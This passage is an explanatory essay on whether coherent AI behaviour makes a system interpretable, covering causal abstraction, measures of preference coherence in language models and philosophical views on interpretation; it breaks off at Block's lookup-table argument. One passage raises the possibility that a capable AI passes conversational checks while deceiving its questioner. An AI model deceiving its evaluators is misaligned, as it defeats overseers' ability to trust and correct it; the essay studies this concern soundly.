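# Does consistent behaviour make an AI system interpretable?

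## The question, and what it means to understand a network

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which people can give a correct account of how a system turns its inputs into its outputs. Behavioural coherence is the degree to which those outputs fit one another across inputs, wordings, contexts and time. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes down a network's method in advance. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. It is still natural to expect coherent systems to be interpretable, because a system that answers steadily and sensibly seems to have a method that people could find and write down.

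*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, for example, describes a network that clinicians trained to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They used 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Given one Biobank photograph from each sex, the network tells which is which about 93 per cent of the time, and it labels 86.5 per cent of single photographs correctly. Clinicians knew of no feature that distinguishes male retinas from female ones. On 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre, accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent. Nearly all of the loss came from patients with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4 per cent for them and 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes. The fovea therefore probably matters to the network, but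 these results don't show how.

Researchers have looked for the answer with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a network's score. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, the maps for female eyes with diabetic damage highlight the macula, the central part of the retina, while the maps for male eyes highlight the optic disc and the outlying blood vessels. *Learning from small data*, which studied different networks, also finds the male signal at the optic disc but finds the female signal mainly in the vessels. It also reports that a network that had mislabelled a photograph often still produced an anatomically sensible map for the correct sex, which makes it hard to treat the map as the reason for the label. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*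 reports that the responsible features remain elusive even after heat maps and quantitative analysis. Even a perfect heat map would show only where the network's evidence is in the image, not how the network uses it.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The photograph enters as a list of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on, usually after a simple extra step such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until a final number comes out. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one photograph to the next. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, so activations change with every photograph.

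A single activation rarely means much. Barez and colleagues report that individual units often respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, so researchers look for patterns across many units. A pattern of activations is a representation of something if it carries information about that thing and later steps use it.

The condition about use matters because the most common tool, the probe, cannot test it. A probe is a small separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can identify nouns from activations in the middle of a language model, the information is present there, but the model might not use it. To find out, the researcher has to intervene by changing an activation or deleting a component, then check how the output changes.

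The mechanism of a behaviour is the series of internal causal steps that produces it, and a circuit is a subset of the network's parts that someone claims carries out those steps. In one well-known circuit in language models, two attention heads (components that move information between words) work together to let the model pick up patterns from the text it is given. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers commonly accept such a claim when the circuit recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of queries, even though the circuit may capture only part of what the whole network does.

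### The argument from coherence to interpretability

Spelled out, the argument that consistent behaviour makes a system interpretable needs three premises:

1. Stability: consistent behaviour comes from stable internal organisation.
2. Uniqueness: the behaviour fixes what that organisation is.
3. Expressibility: people can state that organisation in concepts they have, at a length they can handle.

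If all of these hold, a system that behaves consistently is a system that people can interpret, at least given enough patience.

Stability looks like the safest premise, and it is trivially true if it only means that a network's weights are fixed. But an erratic network has fixed weights too, so this kind of stability cannot explain why one network is coherent and another is not. For the premise to explain the difference, "organisation" has to mean that the network uses the same internal steps across the inputs on which it behaves alike.

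In everyday practice, developers rely on something close to the uniqueness premise. They mostly assess AI systems by their outputs on test inputs, and they take good results on a varied test as a sign that the system has learned the right thing. Barez and colleagues object that the test cannot show this because two models with the same outputs may run radically different computations, one based on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. For example, the retinal network's accuracy is equally compatible with the network measuring the fovea and with it relying on some accidental difference between the photographs.

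A mechanism is expressible only if it has a description that is both short and in familiar terms. A description could meet one condition without the other. It might use only familiar words but run to a million pages, or fit on one line but depend on a quantity nobody has named.

The argument needs all three premises to establish a guarantee. Without one or two of them, it could still support a weaker conclusion, such as that coherent behaviour is evidence of some particular structure inside the network.

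### Degrees and levels of understanding

Interpretability has no single agreed meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used the word for several different properties. He distinguished transparency, meaning some grasp of how a model works, from explanations that people attach to its outputs afterwards, and he divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

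These terms are still in use, though their meanings have changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses all three but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined, which is a property of the finished model rather than its training. The paper also limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. This reflects Lipton's point, which people often forget, that no type of model is inherently readable. A deep enough decision tree, or a linear formula with enough terms, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

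Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who calls a network interpretable has to specify for whom, with what tools and with how much effort. Writing about computer simulations in *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) similarly calls a method opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, a network can become more interpretable without changing if someone builds a better tool for studying it.

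Understanding varies in kind as well as degree, since a person can understand one thing about a system but not another. Almost anyone can predict that a pocket calculator will answer 56 to seven times eight. Far fewer people can name the algorithm, the procedure it uses to multiply, and fewer still could open the case and show which transistors carry out which step. Predicting outputs, naming the algorithm and locating it in the machine correspond loosely to the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982: what a system computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. The fit is loose because Marr's top level also asks why a computation suits its task, and one can predict outputs without knowing that.

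These achievements do not always come in order. Researchers have found a direction in a language model's activations that they can use to make the model more or less likely to refuse a request. This locates refusal in a sense, but does not identify the algorithm behind it. Barez and colleagues add that the direction may not be the only structure, or the whole structure, that represents refusal in the model.

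### The interchange intervention

To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a researcher needs evidence connecting the algorithm's steps to parts of the network. The standard experiment for this is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory behind it with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, and one part of that network is enough to show the procedure.

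The task is to compute a logic gate that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. A network with two hidden units can do this. One hidden unit computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the other computes h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output unit computes y = h₁ + h₂. If y is zero, the answer is 1; otherwise it is 0.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
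| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two different algorithms could produce this column of answers. The mismatch algorithm checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second input is on, and outputs 1 if neither is true. The match algorithm checks whether both inputs are on and whether both are off, and outputs 1 if either is true. They give the same answer for every input, so testing the network from outside can't show which one it follows.

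The experiment begins by pairing steps with parts. Suppose that h₁ carries the reply to an algorithm's first question and h₂ the reply to its second. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a base input, here (1, 1), and a source input, here (0, 1).
2. Run the network on the source and record h₂, which is 1.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite h₂ with the recorded 1. Leave h₁ at the value the base gives it, which is 0.
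4. Read the output. The sum y is now 1, so the answer changes from 1 to 0.
5. Make the same swap in each algorithm and compare.

In the mismatch algorithm, the answer to "is only the second input on?" comes from the source and is yes, so the output becomes 0, as in the network. In the match algorithm, the answer to "are both inputs off?" comes from the source and is no, but the answer to "are both inputs on?" still comes from the base and is yes. The algorithm outputs 1 where the network output 0, so this version of the match hypothesis is false. Pairing the units with the two questions the other way round also fails, because the base (0, 0) with the same source then produces the same kind of error. The mismatch algorithm agrees with the network on every possible swap.

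The experiment is powerful because it creates combinations of internal values that no ordinary input produces. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, swapping h₂ sets both hidden units to 1, a state that never occurs in the table. Algorithms that agree on all ordinary inputs can disagree in that state.

Geiger and colleagues build a general definition on this idea, which they call causal abstraction. Let L be the low-level system (the network) and H the high-level one (the algorithm). A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a correct abstract description if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

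τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The algorithm may leave out parts of the network. In the full example, the network has four inputs, eight hidden units and one output, and the matching algorithm has no counterpart for four of the hidden units. It also combines h₁ and h₂ into one variable, which records whether the two inputs agree. This coarser account also passes its tests, which suggests that more than one account of a network may be correct.

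In a network with two hidden units, a person can try every pairing and every swap by hand. A large language model has far too many candidates for that, so the researcher has to guess which algorithm and which parts to test. A successful swap shows that an intervention changes a behaviour, but Barez and colleagues stress that this is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Why a system may resist understanding

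People call a system opaque when they cannot say how it works, but the reasons they cannot may differ. One reason is lack of access. A loan applicant sees the decision but not the model behind it, and outside researchers often cannot see the activations of a commercial system. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* quotes a 2016 definition by Jenna Burrell, written from the recipient's point of view, in which whoever receives the output rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" the inputs led to it. The definition describes the recipient's situation well but does not identify the cause, since the same person might understand no more if they had the weights.

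Even a fully disclosed system can contain too much detail for anyone to understand. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the classic definition: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. He argues that most simulations involve computations so fast and so numerous that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them. Beisbart replies that opacity depends on what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at each date, scientists can know them quite well. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each of them is relevant. This is a good objection, and it applies to networks too.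 Nobody needs to follow every multiplication to understand a network if there is a coarser description that is both correct and short. The expressibility premise concerns whether such a description exists.

A person with full access and ample time may also still lack the concepts needed to understand a system. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The printout would hold all the facts, but a reader without the ideas of turbulence or temperature could search it and never find them. Physicists have those ideas, but the equivalent ideas for a trained network may not exist yet. Barez and colleagues accordingly define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. This is also why Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) can argue, in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable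 Explainability*, that systems sometimes remain opaque even when they are deterministic and fully specified.

Publishing the weights solves a lack of access, better tools and more labour make the detail easier to handle, and missing concepts have to be invented. Access is not the main obstacle in the retinal case, because researchers drew heat maps, which depend on a network's internal values. The network might be adding up thousands of faint differences, or it might be measuring one simple proportion of the eye that anatomists have not named, and no published result shows which.

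### Four combinations

Coherence and readability can vary independently. A decision tree of three or four levels has both, because it treats similar cases the same way and anyone can trace a case from the top to the answer. The game-playing networks for chess, Go and shogi are also coherent, but they are opaque. They consistently recommend excellent moves, but experts often have to study the machine's play to work out the reasons for a move.

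A customer-service program with a dozen keyword rules could be incoherent but readable. Asked whether a shop gives refunds, it might answer yes if the question contains "refund" and no if it contains "money back". The contradiction and its cause are easy to see because the two rules are next to each other on the page. Image-recognition networks can be both incoherent and opaque. Lipton recalls the discovery that changes too small for a person to see could make such a network misclassify a picture. The network then gives different labels to two images that look identical, and the reason is not obvious from the many thousands of weights involved.

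The keyword program matters to the argument as much as the chess network does. It is readable because it is short and written in ordinary words, not because it is coherent. The same may be true of the small decision tree, which is also short and uses ordinary words. A defender of the argument can reply that the chess network is opaque only to the tools people now have. This is fair, since opacity is always relative to tools, but the question then becomes whether coherent behaviour ensures that an account of the network exists, in concepts people have or could acquire, and short enough for them to use.

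## Behavioural coherence and how it is measured

Researchers use "coherent" for at least five different properties, and a system can have one of them while lacking another. An argument based on coherent behaviour therefore has to specify which property is meant. For each property, the table shows what a tester compares and gives an example of how a shop's chatbot could fail.

| Kind of coherence | What the tester compares | A failure |
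|---|---|---|
| Repeat stability | Answers to the same prompt on separate runs | It grants a refund on one run and refuses it on the next |
| Rewording stability | Answers to prompts that mean the same thing | It says yes to "refund" and no to "money back" |
| Logical and probabilistic consistency | Answers to different questions that constrain one another | It says that customers can return everything, but not hats |
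| A single ranking | Choices between many pairs of options | It recommends red over blue, blue over green, and green over red |
| Stable goals or character | Conduct early and late in a long task | After fifty messages it begins to argue against shop policy |

The keyword program with the two refund rules gives the same answer on every run, so it has perfect repeat stability, but it still fails when the input is reworded. Language models can show the same pattern. Their repeat stability depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs nearly always agree.

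*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calculates how much of the variation in a model's moral judgements across different forms of a question would appear if the tester simply ran the same form again. It covers 23 combinations of model and setting, including versions of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude. In the median case, repetition accounts for 9.8 per cent of the variation and the form of the question for 90.2 per cent. For Claude models with reasoning turned off, repetition accounts for less than 5 per cent. These proportions don't show how large the inconsistency is, but a tester who only repeated prompts would miss most of it.

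Probabilities can also be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent chance of a postal strike and an 80 per cent chance of no strike. It also says that a parcel has a 90 per cent chance of being late if there is a strike and a 10 per cent chance if there isn't. The law of total probability then fixes the overall chance of a late parcel:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

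A model's answers can conflict even when its probabilities for a strike and no strike add up to 1. This happens if it answers 40 per cent when asked directly about an outcome, but its other estimates imply a different figure. *Latent Coherence* (2026) finds that frontier models' probabilities for the possible states of a hidden factor typically sum to within 0.02 of 1, but their direct answers often differ from what those probabilities imply. Replacing the direct answer with the implied one would restore consistency, but it would bring the model closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases.

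### From choices to a utility function

Much of the recent debate concerns whether a model's preferences fit one ranking. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse in 80 per cent of trials, the horse over a pet parrot in 70 per cent, and the parrot over the kayak in 60 per cent. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking fits all three.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No utility function can match all three preferences in the cycle, because the kayak's number would have to be higher than the horse's, the horse's higher than the parrot's, and the parrot's higher than the kayak's.

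Since the choices vary from trial to trial, a researcher can also calculate how often a cycle would appear if they drew one choice at random for each pair. A cycle can run in either direction, so the probability is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36.

A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, which gives a baseline for judging low cycle rates.

To fit a utility function to choices like these, researchers often use a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), drawn from a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is then

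P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and the researcher checks how well they predict choices that the fitting procedure did not use.

If the square root in the example is 1, an 80 per cent preference for the kayak over the horse requires a gap of 0.84 between their means, and a 70 per cent preference for the horse over the parrot requires a gap of 0.52. The kayak's mean is then 1.37 above the parrot's (adding the unrounded gaps), so the model should choose the kayak over the parrot about 91 per cent of the time, but it does so only 40 per cent of the time. Changing the variances can't fix this, because the formula gives a probability above one half only to the outcome with the higher mean.

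The totals across runs can form a cycle even when the choices within each run are consistent. Suppose a model ranks the options kayak, horse, parrot on a third of its runs, horse, parrot, kayak on another third, and parrot, kayak, horse on the rest. Kayak then beats horse, horse beats parrot, and parrot beats kayak, each in two thirds of runs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines this possibility by inferring several rankings from one model's repeated choices, and reports that they predict its preferences better.

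### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by replying only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to select informative ones.

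The researchers mostly measured scale by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Their fitted utilities also predicted choices outside the fitting data more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fit implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

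They also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations as it read the outcome's description. In larger models, these predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as the original utility fit did. The activations therefore contain information about the ranking, but probing alone doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose.

Some models tended to pick the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it labelled. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other. They averaged the answers across both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and found that the utilities fit better. Their interpretation is plausible for pairs of similar value, but the fit would also improve if a habit of favouring one letter were hiding weak preferences. In either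 case, the high coherence scores describe choices after the researchers have averaged out one kind of inconsistency.

### Changing the format

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question and changed the option labels. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. Every version still required a choice between two options.

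Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, using a four-point scale with no neutral answer and a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others, much as the earlier study had reported. On the five-point scale, it chose the midpoint for every pair of countries.

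*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 language models gave neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time when asked about their preferences in a format that allowed "equal preference" or "depends". Such answers undermine the inference from a forced ranking to a general willingness to trade one group's lives for another's. They don't show that forced choices are random, because a person might have a slight leaning that only appears under pressure to choose, and a model could have something similar.

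Even smaller changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, varying whether the answer options ran from high to low or low to high and whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating two cover letters also changed some of its preferences substantially.

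Numerical judgements raise a similar problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's average judgements fit a single set of dollar values, one for each item, and concludes that they do not.

### Varying one thing at a time

A utility function can fit one list of choices well but fail to extend to similar cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from the Mazeika study. They rewrote each outcome as a ladder of seven versions, each with more of one desirable feature than the last. For an outcome about an endangered species, the ladder might run from a slightly slower decline to a full recovery. After checking the ladders with another language model, they kept 100.

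They then compared every version with 30 statements from outside its ladder, using 20 trials for each pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose an outcome at least as often when the outcome improves. A model that chooses version four over an outside statement in 50 per cent of trials, but version five in only 48 per cent, fails on that comparison. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives one curve of seven win rates. Each model has 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that never fall.

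When models chose directly between two versions on the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But only 59.5 per cent of their curves never fell. The models could therefore recognise the improvements, but did not carry them over reliably to other comparisons. The scores varied widely:

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
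| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest, so coherence scores did not rise steadily with model size. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three models in the family but lowered the score of GLM-4.5. Models scored lowest on religion and personal freedom, where Ajayi and colleagues suggest they may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data.

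The measure counts a fall from 90 to 85 per cent as a failure, even though the model still prefers the improved outcome to the outside statement and there is no cycle. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, GLM-4.5 passed on only 10.1 per cent of curves. Yet a statistical test found an ordered trend in 87.4 per cent of them, so many of its failures are probably small dips. The measure also passes a model that makes the same choice at every level, because a flat curve never falls. The curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, which may explain part of its high score. The experiment gives good evidence that a well-fitting utility function can hide local inconsistencies, but the percentages are a poor guide to how serious those inconsistencies are.

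A ranking can also predict choices without predicting other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to some of the choices made by seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the fitted utilities motivated the models, their work should have been better when they preferred the promised outcome.

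The models did not write better when promised an outcome they preferred. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome chose the work written for a preferred one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since an explicit appeal to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. Promising to fund a harmful cause made the work worse. A defender of utility fitting can reply that a model may have real preferences and still work equally hard for anyone, as many professionals do. Even so, the experiment shows that coherence in one kind of task doesn't automatically extend to another.

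### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Researchers can also study coherence through a system's mistakes. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is mistaken but coherent, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time is not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish these cases by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. For multiple-choice questions, let y be the correct answer, f the probabilities that the model gives to the options on one run, and f̄ a type of average of those probabilities over many runs. The two parts are then

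bias² = D(y‖f̄) and variance = the average of D(f̄‖f) over runs,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The main score, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

The score is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs, from 0 (all of the error is consistent) to 1 (none of it is). A model can therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still get a higher score.

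The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

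Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a symptom of a model already struggling rather than a cause of incoherence. That explanation would also fit the benefits of reasoning in most of the ladder experiments. Averaging several answers helped too, since the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged.

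As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias (consistent error) and less variance (inconsistent error), but bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

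*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with this measure when each run gives a single answer instead of a spread of probabilities. The average then puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and the formula counts every mistake as variance, however rare mistakes are. Let m be the share of runs that give the most common answer and g the share that give the correct one. Up to a common factor, bias² is about m − g and variance is about 1 − m, so the error is about 1 − g. Two invented models show the effect on a single question:

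| | Correct answer | Same wrong answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Larger model | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

The larger model is more accurate and more likely to repeat its answers, yet it gets the highest possible incoherence score. Improving a model can therefore raise its incoherence score even as its answers become more consistent. On real models, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* finds higher error-incoherence in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But four alternative measures of incoherence fall from the smallest to the largest model in every family tested.

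This seriously weakens the claim that larger models become less coherent. The finding about reasoning length has some independent support. Hägele and colleagues measured how much answers to open-ended safety questions varied in meaning, without dividing by total error, and this variation also rose with reasoning length.

### The reach of a coherence score

A coherence score covers only the inputs tested. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines tests of whether a system can identify which expressions refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. Language models did well on the standard tests but often failed after small changes to the context that would not have troubled a person. In the preference studies, a new answer option or a slightly improved outcome also exposed inconsistencies that the original questions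 had missed.

There is especially little evidence about whether goals stay stable over long tasks. Mazeika and colleagues placed their preference questions after increasingly long extracts from software-engineering logs and found that the fitted utilities barely changed, so unrelated technical text did not disturb the models' stated preferences. An agent that works for hours also faces obstacles, new instructions and the results of its own mistakes, any of which could change what it pursues.

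Even perfect coherence on every possible input would not show what produces it. Suppose two programs choose between pairs of the 500 outcomes in the Mazeika study. One stores a number for each outcome and picks the outcome with the higher number. The other stores only a list of the winners of all 124,750 pairs. If the list agrees with the numbers, both programs make the same choices, never produce a cycle and fit the same utility function perfectly, but only the first contains utilities that an interpreter could find.

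## Whether predictable behaviour is understanding enough

Someone who thinks coherence is enough can accept that these two programs work differently but deny that the difference matters. Both choose as if they ranked the 500 outcomes in the same order, and anyone who knows that order can predict either program's next choice and explain its last one. People can likewise tell that a neighbour wants to borrow a ladder without inspecting the neighbour's neurons. On this view, a coherent system is already interpretable, and an account of its mechanism would be helpful but unnecessary.

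### Beliefs and desires read from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of dealing with a system the intentional stance. A person who adopts it treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it probably wants, then predict that it will do whatever makes sense given both. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports Dennett's view that evolution has disposed people to take this stance towards anything that seems to act rationally, because doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

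The intentional stance works only on systems that are reasonably coherent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. That is enough to predict that the heating will come on, whether the device contains a metal strip or a microchip. If the thermostat switched the heating on and off at unrelated temperatures, no goal would fit its behaviour, and someone would have to study its wiring to predict what it would do.

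Donald Davidson imagined a radical interpreter, who has to make sense of a speaker with no prior knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, the interpreter can't tell what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. If the speaker makes the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past, the sound might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "fox" if the speaker mistakes rabbits for foxes.

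Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together and that, in the simplest cases, they are about the things that cause them. The interpreter then provisionally takes the sound to mean "rabbit" and tests this guess against more of what the speaker says and does, adjusting the beliefs and meanings attributed to the speaker together until neither needs further change. Any particular guess may be wrong, but Davidson held that nobody can interpret a speaker without the principle.

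Strictly, this shows that anyone who is interpretable must be largely coherent, but the defender needs the converse, that anyone who is largely coherent is interpretable. Davidson's wider view supports the converse. He thought that talk of beliefs and meanings describes patterns in a speaker's behaviour, not separate items hidden behind it. If he is right, someone who has found the pattern has nothing more to learn about what the speaker believes and means.

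One problem is that charitable interpretation partly guarantees its own success. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, observes that under Davidson's method any successful interpreter must conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers charitably and finds them sensible has therefore learned less than it seems. The finding is informative only if the interpretation makes predictions that could fail, as the fitted preferences did when researchers added a neutral option.

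Another problem is that several interpretations can fit the same behaviour. Suppose an AI travel assistant packs an umbrella. This makes sense if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability it gives to rain, L is how bad it considers getting wet, and c is the cost of carrying the umbrella. Let c be 5. An assistant that thinks rain unlikely but dreads it (p = 0.2, L = 50) packs the umbrella, and so does one that thinks rain quite likely but minds it less (p = 0.5, L = 20). In both cases p × L is 10. A bet on the weather would separate them, because it depends on p but not on L.

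Davidson accepted that some of this indeterminacy would remain even after the interpreter had seen all the relevant behaviour, but he thought it harmless. Two complete interpretations can differ in the way Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do, with different numbers for the same temperature.

That comparison is reasonable when the evidence is complete, but testers never have complete evidence. Chalmers points out that an AI system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group, or might have such refusals as a goal. The results of a short test could easily fit both descriptions, although the two systems would behave very differently if put in charge of lending. So two interpretations that fit the same tests may differ in an important way.

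Chalmers also notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from interpretation based on behaviour alone. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis asked how to get from all the physical facts about a person to that person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody has all those facts about a human being, but researchers who have an AI system's weights have something close to the equivalent, so they have no reason to limit themselves to its behaviour.

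### Understanding through interaction

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater compares AI systems with people. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and people can't inspect their own, let alone anyone else's. They deal with each other by asking for reasons, pointing out contradictions and seeing how an answer changes when an assumption changes. Chater recommends doing the same with AI systems, and continuing after their release.

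One objection is that a language model's stated reasons may have no reliable connection with the computation that produced its answer. Chater replies that people have a similar failing. They often make up plausible reasons for their choices afterwards, without meaning to mislead anyone, because they have no access to the process that led to the choice. Conversation still works because people test each other's reasons instead of just accepting them.

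This makes his proposal more robust than asking a model to explain itself. Suppose a lending assistant refuses an application and gives low income as the reason. The applicant can submit the form again with a higher income. If the assistant still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it approves the loan, the applicant has learned that the decision depends on income, but not how. The assistant might compare income with a fixed threshold, or find the most similar past applicant and copy that decision.

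Chater acknowledges that people have good grounds for expecting other people's goals to resemble their own, because they share a type of brain, an evolutionary history and a bodily life, and that they lack these grounds with an AI system. He adds that a capable system could pass every check in conversation and still be unreliable, or could even be trying to deceive its questioner, and he accepts that research on internal mechanisms still matters for safety. His argument is mainly about everyday trust and is convincing on that subject, but it doesn't show that conversation reveals how a system works.

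### Block's lookup table

The standard objection to judging a mind by its behaviour dates from 1981, when the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without thinking. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. His argument has five steps:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
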